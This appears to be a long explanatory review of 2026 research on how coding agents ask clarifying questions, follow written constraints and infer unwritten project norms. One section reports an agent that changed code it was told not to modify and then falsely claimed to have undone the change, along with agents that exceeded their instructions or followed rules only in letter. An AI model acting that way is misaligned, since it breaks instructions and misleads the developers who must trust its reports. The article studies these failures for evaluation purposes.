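*SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much asking questions helps, using 100 tasks based on real Upwork freelance jobs that each paid at least $4,000. The agent receives an incomplete request, questions a simulated client with no limit on how long, and then builds the software without further help. A task counts as a success only if the software passes every test.

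GPT-5.6 Luna succeeded on 6% of the tasks when it couldn't ask questions, 49% when it could, and 75% when it had the complete requirements from the start. The figures for GLM-5.3 Flash were 5%, 39% and 71%. Li and colleagues tested nine models with questions allowed. GPT-6 Astra did best with 67%, followed by Claude Opus 5 with 63% and Claude Fable 5.1 with 60%. With only 100 tasks, the gaps between these three could be due to chance. The study, from October, doesn't include GPT-6.2 Astra or Fable 5.2.

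The rise from 6% to 49% probably overstates how much an agent's questions would help a human client. The tests require specific inputs and outputs, and the agent can learn some of these only from the client, so an agent that can't ask might write sensible software and still fail. The simulated clients are also unusually helpful, because they have the complete requirements and another model checks each reply for accuracy.

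Real clients take longer to explain what they want. Li and colleagues tracked when requirements missing from the initial request came up in the original Upwork conversations. On average, about 69% appeared in the first quarter of a conversation. An early interview could have caught many of the rest, but the finding fits Shihipar's warning that planning won't catch everything.

Writing a plan might also improve an agent's work, even if it asks no questions. *Don't Guess, Just Ask* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) separates the effect of writing a plan from the effect of asking questions. In the study, GPT-5.6 Sol built software in Codex from a one-line idea, from a requirements document it had expanded from that idea alone, or from a document it had written after questioning a simulated user. Each row below is scored differently, so the scores are comparable only within a row.

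| Software | One-line idea | Document without questions | Document after questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games | 0.012 | 0.273 | 0.418 |
| Small apps | 0.451 | 0.543 | 0.943 |
| Websites | 0.271 | 0.384 | 0.659 |

Writing a document helped even when the model asked no questions, presumably because the model can predict what such games and websites usually need. Asking questions improved the results further, and for apps and websites this gain was much larger than the gain from the document alone. Some of the gain from questions is artificial, because Chen and colleagues reconstructed the simulated user's requirements partly from the benchmarks' scoring materials, so an agent that asked questions also learned how its work would be marked. The one-line ideas were also much vaguer than the secretary's brief, so questions had more to add.

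The user's answers also affect how well the agent captures the requirements. On a scale from −1 to 1, GPT-5.6 Sol's documents scored 0.84 for agreement with the true requirements when the simulated user gave precise answers, 0.68 when the user was vague, and 0.66 when the user kept changing their mind. Only 8% of its questions to vague users established any of the true requirements. According to *Asking What Matters* (2026), a good question must be relevant to the task, and the person asked must be able to answer it. The secretary could answer a question about the number of bookings, but probably not one about whether to process them in the background. A model trained on these two criteria matched the results of GPT-5, now an old model, with an average of 3.0 questions per task instead of 5.1.

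In all these experiments, the agent had been set up to ask for clarification. Agents that have to decide for themselves whether to ask often don't. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3, on 48 practical computer tasks with various pieces of information blurred or removed. Across these conditions, agents asked for clarification in 26.6% of runs in one harness and in 8.5% to 10.7% of runs in the other three, including Codex.

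Removing the goal of a task cut the completion rate from 77% to 14%. Removing the constraints left it at about 78%, but more than 95% of runs then broke a constraint that the agent hadn't seen. Huang and colleagues observe that agents rarely ask when constraints are unclear. A missing goal usually stops the work, which gives the agent a reason to ask. But an agent can finish a hall's booking page without knowing how many bookings the hall takes, so nothing forces it to ask.

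None of these experiments grades the structure of the finished program, and Li and colleagues leave that structure entirely to the agent. The closest evidence comes from *From Textual Requirements to Microservice Architectures* (2026), which examines how well language models turn written requirements into plans for systems made of many small services. Plan quality depended strongly on how clear and consistent the requirements were. Worked examples in the prompt reduced omissions and unsupported additions. If questions make requirements clearer, they should also improve the architecture, but the study doesn't test this.

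### What an agent can plan from a short brief

Agents do best at the parts of planning that draw on general knowledge. For the booking page, an agent can list the tasks, put the database table before the functions that use it, propose a database rule to prevent double bookings, and plan a test for each requirement. Chen and colleagues found gains from a document written without asking the user questions, which suggests that this knowledge is useful even when the user adds nothing to it.

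Developers were using language models for design before coding agents became common. In *Using LLMs in Software Design*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied 291 design conversations between developers and ChatGPT from May 2023 to January 2025, and surveyed 65 practitioners in June 2025. The developers mostly looked up design knowledge or asked for code to fit a design, and most of the tasks concerned details rather than overall architecture. Survey respondents valued the help with choosing technology and catching design flaws early. They complained about long-winded answers, incorrect code and the models' dependence on project context. Neither sample is likely to be typical, because only about 6% of the people invited to the survey gave usable answers, and the study included only conversations that developers had chosen to share.

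A developer who gets advice from a chatbot has to apply it to the project, and can reject it if it doesn't fit. A coding agent can act on its own recommendation within minutes, so an unsuitable one may go unnoticed until somebody reads the code.

Dividing up the work is harder for an agent than listing it. The eight commits on jmmv.dev followed a workable order, but the boundaries between them were useless. Parnas advised drawing boundaries around decisions that are likely to change. The secretary's brief doesn't indicate which decisions those are, and only someone who knows the hall could tell the agent. For example, the committee might be thinking of renting out the kitchen, or might have voted never to take online payments.

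The right scale for the design also depends on facts missing from the brief, though a capable model may well guess them correctly. A single server and SQLite both suggest a small organisation, and Fable 5 reasoned from similar clues when it wrote a small cache instead of using Redis. But a plan can look just as orderly when the guess is wrong, and the secretary can't spot the mistake from the words "booking requests enter a queue".

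The secretary could spot the mistake if the plan listed the agent's assumptions in ordinary language. She or he could easily correct "This design assumes several hundred bookings an hour" without knowing how to program. Once the secretary changes the figure to forty a week, the agent has a stated constraint and no longer has to guess.

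## Keeping to constraints that are written down

A stated constraint is useful only if the agent keeps to it and the program still works. An agent working for the village hall might break one of the three limits (one server, SQLite and no new packages), for example by installing a calendar package. Or it might keep to all three and make more mistakes as a result. Repeating a rule in capital letters may stop an agent from breaking it, but won't help if the agent already obeys the rule and writes bad database code.

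*Constraint Decay* (Dente, Satriani and Papotti, 2026) measured how agents' results change as a brief adds rules about a program's structure. As the number of rules grew, the agents still nearly always followed them, but their programs worked less well.

### One web service under four levels of rules

In the main experiment, the agent had to build the server side of a small publishing website, where users register, write articles, comment and follow one another. A specification of about 500 lines defined how the server should respond at 19 addresses. The experiment varied the rules about how to build the server while keeping this specification the same.

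Every brief named one of eight web frameworks, which are packages that handle the routine work of receiving and answering web requests. Some briefs also prescribed a layered architecture, with separate layers for receiving requests, applying the site's rules, reading and writing data, and defining the data. Each layer had its own folder and could depend only on the layer below it. Some briefs required a database, either SQLite or PostgreSQL (which runs as a separate server).

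The remaining rule required an object-relational mapper. A relational database stores data in tables, which programmers query in a language called SQL, but most programs handle data as objects, such as an article with an author and a list of comments. A mapper is a package that translates between tables and objects, so programmers can write most database operations in the language they already use.

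Level L0 specifies only the framework. L1 adds one of the three rules, L2 adds two, and L3 adds all three. A mapper needs a database, so each framework has ten valid combinations of rules, which makes 80 tasks. All are greenfield tasks, in which the agent starts from an empty folder.

The same test suite scores every program. It sends 32 requests and makes 291 assertions, or single checks, such as whether a reply contains the user's email address. The assertion pass rate is the share of assertions that succeed, averaged over all runs. Separate programs inspect the code for broken rules, and a run that breaks a rule scores zero. Pass@1, the share of single attempts that pass every assertion, is much stricter. A program that fails one of the 291 assertions has an assertion pass rate of 99.7% but counts as a failure for pass@1.

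The two measures can differ widely. In the best result at L3, the model MiniMax-M2.5 passed 78.6% of assertions, but only 8.3% of its attempts were perfect. Dente and colleagues rely mainly on the assertion pass rate because it gives partial credit. But that rate doesn't measure how much of the program is correct, because the tests run in a fixed order and later ones need things that earlier ones created, such as a login token. One wrong line in the login code could make a large part of the suite fail.

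### The fall from L0 to L3

GPT-5.2's results show both the size of the effect and how uneven it is.

| Level | Rules in addition to the framework | Assertion pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | None | 78.2% |
| L1 | Layers | 49.3% |
| L2 | Layers, PostgreSQL | 27.1% |
| L3 | Layers, PostgreSQL, mapper | 48.0% |

The score fell by 29 points when the brief added layers and by another 22 when it added PostgreSQL, then recovered 21 points when it added the mapper. Dente and colleagues suggest that naming a mapper made it clearer to GPT-5.2 how the program should access its data. If so, a rule can make a job easier by settling something the agent would otherwise have to decide.

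The recovery may also be partly luck. To save money, Dente and colleagues ran GPT-5.2 on only 16 of the 80 tasks, four at each level, so a single task could move a level's average by up to 25 points. MiniMax-M2.5, on the same 16 tasks, did slightly better with layers than without them. Changes in score from one level to the next are therefore unreliable for any one model. The overall fall in scores is much better supported, because all eleven combinations of model and harness scored lower at L3 than at L0.

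Combinations that passed more than half the assertions at L0 lost an average of 30 points by L3, or about 40% of their starting score. Individual losses ranged from 14 to 45 points. Dente and colleagues give the same average in the abstract of the version presented in October 2026 at COLM, a conference on language models. The models tested are now old, and OpenAI has replaced GPT-5.2 several times, so this average is not an estimate of how much GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2 would lose under the same rules.

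Dente and colleagues compared pairs of tasks that differed in only one rule to find how much that rule reduced performance. For example, they compared a layered Flask program that had to use SQLite with the same program with no prescribed database.

| Rule added | Average change in assertion pass rate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| PostgreSQL | −19.3 points | 2.5 |
| SQLite | −14.3 points | 2.5 |
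| Layered architecture | −9.1 points | 1.6 |
| SQLAlchemy, a mapper for Python | −1.5 points | 2.1 |
| Sequelize, a mapper for JavaScript | −0.6 points | 2.2 |

Any increase in errors from requiring a mapper is too small to distinguish from zero. But these comparisons start from programs that already have a database, so they show only that using a mapper is about as hard for an agent as writing SQL directly. Requiring a database in the first place causes considerably more errors. This study suggests that SQLite would cause the most errors of the village hall's three constraints, although the booking page is far smaller than the publishing site.

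### Why the programs failed

Dente and colleagues used GPT-5.2 to sort the failed runs of two models by cause. A person checked 50 of its finer classifications and agreed with 49. Qwen3-Coder-Next failed 194 of its 240 runs. In 71% of those failures the logic was faulty, meaning the server started and accepted the right requests but behaved incorrectly. In 12% the server didn't start, and in 9% the program was incomplete. Rule violations made up 1%, or about two runs. MiniMax-M2.5 had only 28 failed runs to examine, and none was caused by a rule violation.

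Nearly half of Qwen3-Coder-Next's logic errors came from database code, where some queries returned the wrong data and others crashed. Another 23% of its logic errors were login faults, mostly because the program misread the prefix of the login token. Half of MiniMax-M2.5's logic errors came from one quirk of the Fastify framework, which rejects a certain type of request if it has no content.

Nearly all of the decline comes from programs that don't work properly, which is further evidence that the agents weren't simply ignoring the rules. If runs that break a rule keep their marks instead of scoring zero, the average loss only falls from about 30 points to 28.

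However, the checks the agents passed were less strict than a careful review would be. A program counted as layered if it had three of the four layers and no lower layer imported code from a higher one. It counted as using SQLAlchemy if it imported the package, even if it then bypassed the mapper and sent its own SQL to the database.

### Disobedience or harder work

The "decay" may partly reflect the extra work in the L3 programs, rather than a weakening ability to follow rules. The L0 brief doesn't require a database, so an agent can keep every article in the program's memory. The articles would be lost if the program restarted, but the tests never restart it. An agent that has to use PostgreSQL must design tables, connect to the server and write queries, and any of these steps can go wrong. Human programmers would probably make more mistakes at L3 too.

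The amount of text the models wrote is consistent with this. Average output rose from about 13,000 tokens per run at L0 to 26,000 at L3. GPT-5.2 wrote the most at L2, where it scored worst, and somewhat less at L3, where its score recovered.

Differences between frameworks support the same interpretation. Averaged over three of the weaker models and all levels, the assertion pass rate was 51% with Express and 19% with Hono. The specification and tests were the same, and only the framework named in the brief changed. Dente and colleagues think Hono did badly because it needs an extra piece of setup that is probably rare in training data. So replacing one rule with another of the same kind can lower the pass rate as much as adding all three of the others.

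Layered architecture is the best evidence that rules themselves do some harm, because requiring it lowered scores by 9 points, though it adds no features or new technology. But it also spreads the code over more files that have to fit together, and that extra work could explain the drop. A better test would compare agents told to use a database with agents that chose the same database unprompted. If both groups made the same mistakes, the instruction itself would be harmless.

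In a second, somewhat more realistic experiment, Dente and colleagues removed features from existing projects that already had layers, PostgreSQL and a mapper, and asked agents to put them back. GPT-5.2 restored the features perfectly in 50% to 55% of attempts, depending on the harness, and the other models did so less often. The experiment included no version of these projects without the three constraints, so it isn't possible to tell how much of the difficulty came from them.

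*Architecture as Capability Equalizer for Coding Agents* (Canedo, 2026) tested how well six models follow architectural rules by having them build a task-management system that kept its data in memory rather than in a database. The brief divided the system into seven parts and set six firm rules, including bans on outside packages and on direct calls between the services for users, projects, tasks, comments and notifications. These services had to communicate by publishing messages to a shared event bus. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 scored between 97% and 100% on an automatic check of the architecture, whether the brief was in ordinary prose or a more formal notation.

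Those near-perfect scores came from a check that was too easy. When Canedo gave Sonnet 4.6 the same features to build with no architectural guidance, it still scored 96.8%, even though none of its three programs had an event bus. A model acting as judge distinguished the two conditions much better, giving Sonnet 4.6 an average of 3.0 out of 10 for keeping to the architecture when it had no guidance and 7.7 when it had guidance in prose. Writing the rules down made a large difference, but the strongest model in the experiment still didn't follow them perfectly.

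The format of the brief mattered more for weaker models. Gemini 2.5 Flash built a third of the required functions from a prose brief and all of them when the brief included definitions in code. This suggests a secretary with a strong model can state constraints in plain English, at least when the constraints are as clear as "no new packages".

### Rules about how to do the work

Many constraints don't require the agent to build anything extra. A developer might tell it to change files in only one folder, reproduce a bug before fixing it, or list the commands it ran. In *ANCHOR*, Zhu, Lei and colleagues (2026) generated an average of about eight constraints like these for each of 358 tasks from real software projects. They checked both the finished code and the record of what the agent did.

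Adding the constraints hardly affected whether agents completed the tasks. Across 14 combinations of model and harness, the completion rate rose by an average of 0.7 points, with individual changes between −4.1 and +4.5. *Constraint Decay* found a 30-point loss, and the difference fits the idea that this loss came from extra building work. Another possible explanation, which Zhu and colleagues point out, is that an agent can complete a task while ignoring the constraints.

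The agents ignored many of the written constraints. Claude Opus 4.8, which did best, met 70.1% of the individual constraints but satisfied everything on the checklist in only 19.0% of tasks. If it had an independent 70% chance of meeting each of eight constraints, it would get a perfect result in about 6% of tasks (0.7⁸ ≈ 0.06). The real figure is higher, probably because failures cluster in particular tasks and some tasks have fewer constraints.

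The test behind the 19% figure is also harder than it looks. An agent fails a task whether it forgets a line in the final report or makes a change that breaks other people's software. Five engineers who reviewed a sample of the constraints judged 94% of them feasible. If the other 6% were spread evenly, about four in ten tasks with eight constraints would include at least one that the agent couldn't meet while also completing the task. Even a perfect agent might therefore score well below 100%.

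Agents found some types of constraint much easier than others. On average, they met 72% of constraints on dependencies and builds, 67% of those on the scope of changes, 50% of those on workflow, and 41% of those on reporting. The secretary's ban on new packages belongs to the easiest group, but that group had only 49 constraints, so its score is uncertain. When one step had to come before another, agents did both in the right order only 47% of the time.

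A language model labelled the probable cause of each failure. It attributed 38% to the agent not noticing the constraint, 22% to the agent putting something else first, and only 5% to a lack of ability. These labels are guesses based on the constraint and the judge's comments, but they differ sharply from the causes in *Constraint Decay*, probably because the rules in the two studies differ in prominence. An agent can hardly overlook the choice of database while writing a web service, but it can easily forget to list its commands after a repair.

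Results also depend on the harness. GPT-5.4-Mini satisfied 58.5% of all checklist items in the OpenCode harness but 30.8% in Cline. Zhu and colleagues tested Opus 4.8 only in Cline, so its results might differ in Anthropic's own Claude Code.

### Checks that follow a rule but don't enforce it

An agent can also notice a rule and implement it badly. In *When the Application Layer Is Disposable*, Kalumin and Deshpande (2026) tested two newer models, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6-Terra, on writing SQL to update a database of students, instructors and course content. They chose six rules that the database didn't enforce, such as a limit of five advisees per instructor. Each model wrote SQL for six situations, five times each, for 60 trials in total.

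When the prompt didn't mention the rules, none of the 60 answers checked anything. When it listed all six rules, 55 answers included a check, four had none, and one was empty. Listing the rules also made the SQL much longer. For one rule, the average answer grew from 16 words to 153.

Many of the checks were weak. In 40 trials, the SQL made the change only if the rule allowed it, and otherwise did nothing and reported no error. A program that used this SQL carelessly could tell a student that an instructor had accepted them when the database had recorded nothing. In another 15 trials, the SQL checked the rule first and reported an error if the change would break it. But if two requests arrive together, both can pass such a check before either changes the data. Some answers used locks to prevent this, with varying success. Only one of the 60 used PostgreSQL's general protection against this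 and retried when necessary.

The village hall could have the same problem. Suppose two visitors try to book Saturday evening at the same moment. A program that checks for an existing booking before adding a new one may find the session free both times and accept both. It would still pass a test that makes one booking after another. The plain design avoids this because the database itself rejects double bookings.

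The hall's rule is easier than the experiment's rules, which Kalumin and Deshpande chose because most databases have no simple way to declare them. They also inspected the SQL without running it, and the models answered a single prompt. A coding agent that could test its work might catch some of these faults, though probably not those that appear only when two requests coincide. Neither this experiment nor *ANCHOR* includes Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra, so it isn't clear how much the strongest models of late 2026 have improved.

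### Breaches of plain instructions

In September 2025 a developer asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to patch a live web service and told it, "Do NOT modify any existing code, only ADD new code." The agent changed a configuration file anyway, and the service failed to start. When the developer objected, the agent claimed to have undone the change, but it hadn't. It also added a package without checking that the package would run on the hosting service, which caused a crash and an emergency rollback.

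This is one of 547 incidents catalogued in *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* by Al Hasan and Biswas (2026). They collected 16,586 reports from the public issue trackers of 13 AI coding systems, including Claude Code. Three language models voted on which reports described real safety failures, leaving 789. Human reviewers then removed setup errors, feature requests and bugs with no practical impact.

Agents breached an explicit constraint or instruction in 221 of the 547 incidents (40%), making this the most common type of failure. An incident could belong to more than one type. In 89 incidents, the agent lost track of the state of the work or of constraints from earlier in the session. A rule that the secretary types once at the start of a long run could be lost this way. Al Hasan and Biswas rated 326 of the 547 incidents as high or critical severity.

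The catalogue shows that agents have broken very plain instructions and that the damage can be serious, but its figures don't show how often agents disobey. People seldom file a report when an agent does as it was told, and nobody knows how many sessions produced the 16,586 reports. Many reports also leave out the exact prompt, so the only evidence that an instruction was clear may be a frustrated user's account.

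In *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026) come closer to measuring a rate, because they studied ordinary work instead of complaints. They gathered 621 versions of context files from public projects, along with 6,541 commits by Copilot, Claude Code and Codex. If a rule's effect should be visible in a commit, they had a language model write a small program to check it. They could not check a rule such as "run the linter", because running a linter (a tool that looks for common mistakes) may leave no trace in the code.

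The agents followed the rules more often than not, but they followed some consistently and others essentially never. Part of this split is an artefact, since about a quarter of the rules applied to only one commit and so could score only 0% or 100%. A checking program that implements a rule incorrectly could also make it look as if agents always ignore that rule. Still, the split is a reason not to assume that a rule works just because it is in the context file. If an agent breaks the ban on new packages, the volunteer may do better to have a tool block installations than to restate the ban.

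### Obeying a limit and choosing well within it

Even perfect obedience wouldn't settle the village hall's design, because the plain design and the elaborate one both satisfy all three constraints.

*ArchEval* (Wang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tested how well four agents choose among permitted designs, using 20 problems in computer hardware rather than software. In one problem, the agent has to design a chip that runs neural networks inside its memory. The chip must not exceed a certain area, and the network must reach a minimum accuracy. Among designs that meet both limits, the best has the lowest product of energy use and delay. A simulator measures this product, so the researchers can compare each design's score with that of a reference design.

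When the agents could repeatedly simulate and revise their designs in a ready-made setup, all four matched or beat the reference designs overall. In the hardest setting, they received information about the work the hardware had to do but had to submit a design without simulating anything. GPT-5.5, running in Codex, still beat the references by 21% on average and did better than them on 65% of the problems. The other three agents did worse than the references.

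Many designs from the hardest setting ran and were valid. The usual problem was that the agents couldn't tell which of the feasible designs would perform better. Even GPT-5.5's performance predictions were good enough to pass in only 15% of cases. Wang and colleagues consider it plausible that agents can follow limits on area, storage and accuracy today, but not established that they can pick the best design within them.

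In an intermediate setting, the agents received the simulator's source code but had to set up their own experiments, and many didn't produce useful ones. Much of their success with the ready-made setup therefore depended on people having already decided what to measure and how.

The study dates from July 2026 and used one run per problem, and hardware design differs from software design. But the comparison may overstate how well software agents would do, because software projects rarely have a simulator for the qualities that matter most. A coding agent can test whether the booking page works, but no tool can measure how long a volunteer would need to repair the page after a power cut. An agent choosing between the plain design and the elaborate one is therefore in much the same position as the hardware agents without a simulator.

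In a software example from Canedo's experiment, the program has to notify the person assigned to a task when somebody comments on it. The comment service doesn't have that person's name, and the rules forbid it from calling the task service. In the best programs, the router, which receives all incoming requests, supplied the name along with the comment. Other programs intercepted messages or sent them through the router a second time, and some quietly broke the rule. In 11 of the 90 trials, the automatic check found no violation but the judge gave 5 or less out of 10 for keeping to the constraints, because the program had followed a rule's wording but not its purpose.

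An extra rule such as "no background programs" would exclude the elaborate design, but only somebody who already knows what to exclude can write that rule or a test for it. The rule may also get in the way later if the hall's needs change.

Leaving an obvious limit unwritten can be expensive. In another case from Al Hasan and Biswas's catalogue, a developer asked Claude Code to set up cloud services for a 35-megabyte development dataset. The agent chose a database costing $375 a month and duplicated services that already existed. The developer noticed six months later, when a bill arrived for $2,400 instead of about $30. Al Hasan and Biswas mention no budget in the request, though a spending limit of $10 a month would have been simple to state and check.

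## Constraints the project never wrote down

An agent can learn some of the village hall's unstated constraints, such as how the forms handle errors, by reading the existing code. But suppose that two years ago the volunteer made the site send confirmation emails, found that the hosting company blocked them as spam, and removed the feature. The site's files don't show that anyone tried this, so an agent could read all of them and still add confirmation emails to the booking page.

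Code mostly shows the decisions that survived. The reasons for them, the rejected alternatives and the reversed changes are usually in review discussions, old bug reports or the memories of maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts. *Component-based Development for the Era of AI Coding Agents* (Bureš, Plášil and colleagues, 2026) argues that agents therefore have to reconstruct a design's purpose from code that wasn't written to explain it, and keep rediscovering old decisions. This is a position paper, but a bug in Django, a popular web framework, is a well-documented example.

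### A fix that Django had already reversed

Django websites can offer a drop-down list of database records, limited to those that meet a condition. Wesseling reported in *limit_choices_to on a ForeignKey can render duplicate options in formfield* that some of these lists repeated their options. If the hall's site used Django, a list of everyone who had booked this year might show a person with three bookings three times, because the database returns one row for each booking.

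A maintainer added the obvious repair, distinct(), which tells the database to drop repeated rows. But a database has to compare rows to find repeats, and PostgreSQL can't compare some types of data, such as its "point" type for positions on a plane. In *Distinct queries will cause errors with some custom model fields*, a user called urandom reported that queries on tables with such columns now failed. Another developer found a similar problem with long text in Oracle databases. The maintainer reversed the change shortly before the next release.

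Wesseling later proposed a different fix. When another maintainer asked why it had no test reproducing the earlier failure, Wesseling replied that such a test was hard to write. The reason for avoiding distinct() was therefore in the discussion but not in the tests. About ten years after the reversal, developers compared several options and chose Exists(), which has the database check whether each record has at least one match. Each record then appears once, and the database never has to compare whole rows.

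In *Does Pass Rate Tell the Whole Story?*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave this bug to an agent running Gemini 3 Pro. The agent used distinct(), the repair Django had removed a decade earlier, and got full marks because it passed every test. The message attached to the removal explains the problem. An agent that searched the project's full history could find it, but nothing in the current code suggests a reason to look.

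Exists() had a drawback too. Achtemichuk (2021), in *MySQL performance regression in forms.models.apply_limit_choices_to_to_formfield*, reported that the new query took about 25 seconds on a MySQL 5.7 database with 3.4 million users. A maintainer couldn't reproduce the delay on MySQL 8 and closed the report. The right fix depends on which databases a project has to support. The village hall uses only SQLite and could probably use distinct() safely, but Django's maintainers have to allow for databases they don't know about.

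### Turning review discussions into a benchmark

Yu and colleagues built the SWE-Shield benchmark to measure how often agents break constraints like this one. They started from SWE-bench Verified and the harder SWE-bench Pro, two collections of real issues (bug reports and feature requests) from open-source projects. For each issue, an agent writes a set of code changes, called a patch, and tests check whether it works.

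To find the constraints, a language model read the review comments on the projects' pull requests, six at a time, and extracted each design suggestion with the reason for it. It compared the first and final versions of the code to see whether the developers had adopted each suggestion. It then combined similar suggestions into 10,885 design constraints, each with a problem, one or more acceptable solutions, and when each solution applies. Two experienced developers checked 374 of the constraints and judged 90.4% valid.

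Yu and colleagues linked a constraint to an issue if it came from the review of the pull request that resolved the issue or resembled the changes in that pull request. Human annotators rejected more than a quarter of these links, which left 1,787 constraints for 495 issues in six projects.

Three language models vote on whether a patch satisfies a constraint, violates it, or falls outside its conditions. At least two of the three agreed in 95% of cases, but random votes would produce a majority 78% of the time. A more informative comparison is with two developers who reviewed 318 patches. The models' verdicts matched theirs 80.8% of the time, so roughly one verdict in five is open to dispute.

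The design satisfaction rate is the share of patches that have at least one applicable constraint and satisfy all that apply. The design violation rate is the share that break at least one constraint. The remaining patches have no applicable constraints.

### Passing the tests and satisfying the constraints

On the Verified issues, three agents produced these results.

| Agent and model | Passed the tests | Satisfied the constraints | Violated a constraint | No constraint applied |
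|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live-SWE-agent, Gemini 3 Pro | 77.0% | 42.8% | 36.2% | 21.0% |
| Sonar Foundation Agent, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73.8% | 39.2% | 36.7% | 24.2% |
| Lingxi, Kimi-K2 | 70.3% | 32.6% | 43.4% | 24.0% |

The gap between passing tests and satisfying constraints is large, but part of it comes from patches to which no constraint applied, which lower the satisfaction rate without violating any constraint. When at least one constraint applied, the agent with Gemini 3 Pro satisfied all that applied about 54% of the time.

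On the Pro issues, agents passed the tests much less often but satisfied the constraints at least as often, at rates of 39% to 50%. Gemini 2.5 Pro passed the tests on only 13% of those issues but satisfied the constraints on 41.5%. The study's models all date from 2025, so these rates don't describe Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra.

Yu and colleagues used Cramér's V to measure how closely the two outcomes are related. When both outcomes are yes or no, the formula is

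V = √(χ²/n)

Here n is the number of patches, and χ² measures how far the observed counts are from those expected if the two outcomes were unrelated. V is 0 if there is no relationship and 1 if each outcome completely determines the other. The highest value for any agent was 0.12, for Lingxi. Of its patches that passed the tests, 36% satisfied the constraints, compared with 24% of those that failed. Passing the tests is therefore only weak evidence that a patch satisfies the design constraints.

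The real relationship may be a little stronger, because random errors by the judges would partly hide it. Yu and colleagues say their calculation leaves out patches to which no constraint applied, but the published values for the three agents in the table match a calculation that counts those patches as unsatisfactory.

### How human patches compare

Yu and colleagues noticed that some approved human patches also violated the constraints, but they didn't measure how many. Some constraints came from the review of the same pull request that fixed the issue, so its human author may have learned them only when a reviewer objected, while the agents had no reviewer. OpenAI makes a related point about coding benchmarks in general. Issues and fixes in open-source projects often come out of long exchanges between contributors and maintainers, which makes them poor material for testing an agent that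 works alone.

METR (2026) had four maintainers from three projects review 296 agent patches for SWE-bench Verified issues, 265 of which had passed the tests. As a baseline, the maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had already accepted, without knowing which patches came from people. They approved only 68% of the human patches, and METR rescaled the agents' results to treat that rate as 100%. Even after this adjustment in the agents' favor, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the agent patches that passed the tests.

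Some of these rejections weren't about design. Some patches hadn't fixed the problem or had broken other code, and the tests had missed it. Others were verbose or ignored the project's standards. The agents also had only one attempt and no feedback, and METR thinks better prompting could solve many of the remaining problems. The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, improved on Claude Opus 4 mainly in code quality, so models released since may well do better still.

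Research on real pull requests is less useful here because it mixes design problems with many other reasons for rejection. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) classifies 600 rejected pull requests written by agents and attributes 17% of the rejections to failed tests or builds and 4% to features the maintainers didn't want. *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) includes rejections where the agent hit a usage limit.

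Some of the constraints in SWE-Shield may also be little more than preferences. Yu and colleagues excluded simple style rules, but one of their examples of a constraint is a project's preferred way of inserting values into text, which makes no difference to anyone using the program. Another example is that a Django function for locking files should catch only the error that means another program already holds the lock. An agent's patch caught every operating-system error, which could make a serious fault look like a file that is already locked. The violation rate counts both kinds of breach equally, so it doesn't measure how much harm the patches would do.

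### Telling agents what they don't know

Agents still broke many of these constraints after being shown them, so missing information doesn't fully explain the violations. Yu and colleagues gave each agent the relevant constraints for the Pro issues and asked it to revise its patch. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved the most, with its violation rate falling from 37.15% to 30.80%. Every model stayed above 30%, and all except GPT-5 passed the tests less often than before. In one case, the constraint was to reuse a project's existing code for finding minimum and maximum values. The agent's revised patch reused it in some situations and rewrote the same logic in others.

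Missing information probably accounts for more of Sonnet 4.5's violations than the roughly one-sixth that the results suggest. If the judges wrongly flag violations in good patches, some of those would remain however well the agent followed its instructions. The agents were also revising finished patches, and might have done better if they had been given the constraints from the start.

In *SWE-Gate*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) check constraints with tests rather than relying on a model's verdict. They built 303 repair tasks in 75 Python projects around requirements from real code reviews. In one task, a program has to reject an unsupported type of data, and the constraint is that the error message must name the type. One set of tests checks the repair and another checks the constraint.

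When GPT-5.5 wasn't given the constraints, 54.6% of its working repairs satisfied them anyway. When it was given them, 70.5% did, so stating the constraints removed about a third of the violations. Across all four models, 221 of 644 working repairs broke a constraint that was in the agent's instructions. The stronger models had particular trouble with constraints that reached beyond the reported fault, such as extending a repair to similar cases or releasing resources afterwards. Stating the constraints also made the three weaker models produce fewer working repairs. *Constraint Decay* reports a larger drop of this kind from structural rules.

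The exact percentages are uncertain because a language model built these tasks and each agent tried each task only once under each condition. But the results indicate that missing information is not the only problem. At least these models could know a constraint and still fail to apply it everywhere it mattered.

### What agents can recover from a repository

Agents pick up a good deal from existing code. *Acquiring and Verifying Repository Norms for Coding Agents* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested three small models on 121 tasks from six Python projects. Each project had norms for contributors, all with some support in the project's own files. Without extra guidance, the agents met 88% to 96% of the norms about how the program should behave, but only 25% to 34% of those about accompanying work, such as tests and documentation. They met 43% to 52% of the norms that the task description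 left out.

Some of the norms that agents missed were visible in the project's documentation or code. The contributors' guide for Jinja, a tool for generating web pages from templates, requires a change log entry with every code change. An agent extended a Jinja function and passed all 171 checks, but didn't update the change log. In Tiktoken, which splits text into tokens, the existing code repairs certain malformed characters that would otherwise cause an error, and a comment explains why. An agent added a second way of processing text without including the repair, and its code passed all 18 checks.

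An agent that notices a pattern still has to work out how far it extends. Several Jinja functions that pick one item from a list return an "undefined" value when the list is empty. The pattern doesn't extend to every function that reduces a list to a single value. Given an empty list, the function that adds up the items returns zero, and the one that joins them returns empty text. He, Zhang and colleagues built a tool that proposes norms and then searches the code for counterexamples like these. About one in seven of the norms they sampled from its output was still wrong.

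Giving an agent more code to read may not help much. In *PRAXIS*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested an agent running DeepSeek-V3.2 on specialised projects. It solved 19.1% of tasks, and about 23% when they supplied all the existing code that a correct solution depended on. In one failure, the agent had to set up a document search system. Code elsewhere in the program put each search query into a standard template, and the documents needed the same template to match the queries properly. No comment or documentation mentioned this. The agent's code ran without errors but would have given worse search results, and nothing in its reasoning suggested that it suspected a gap.

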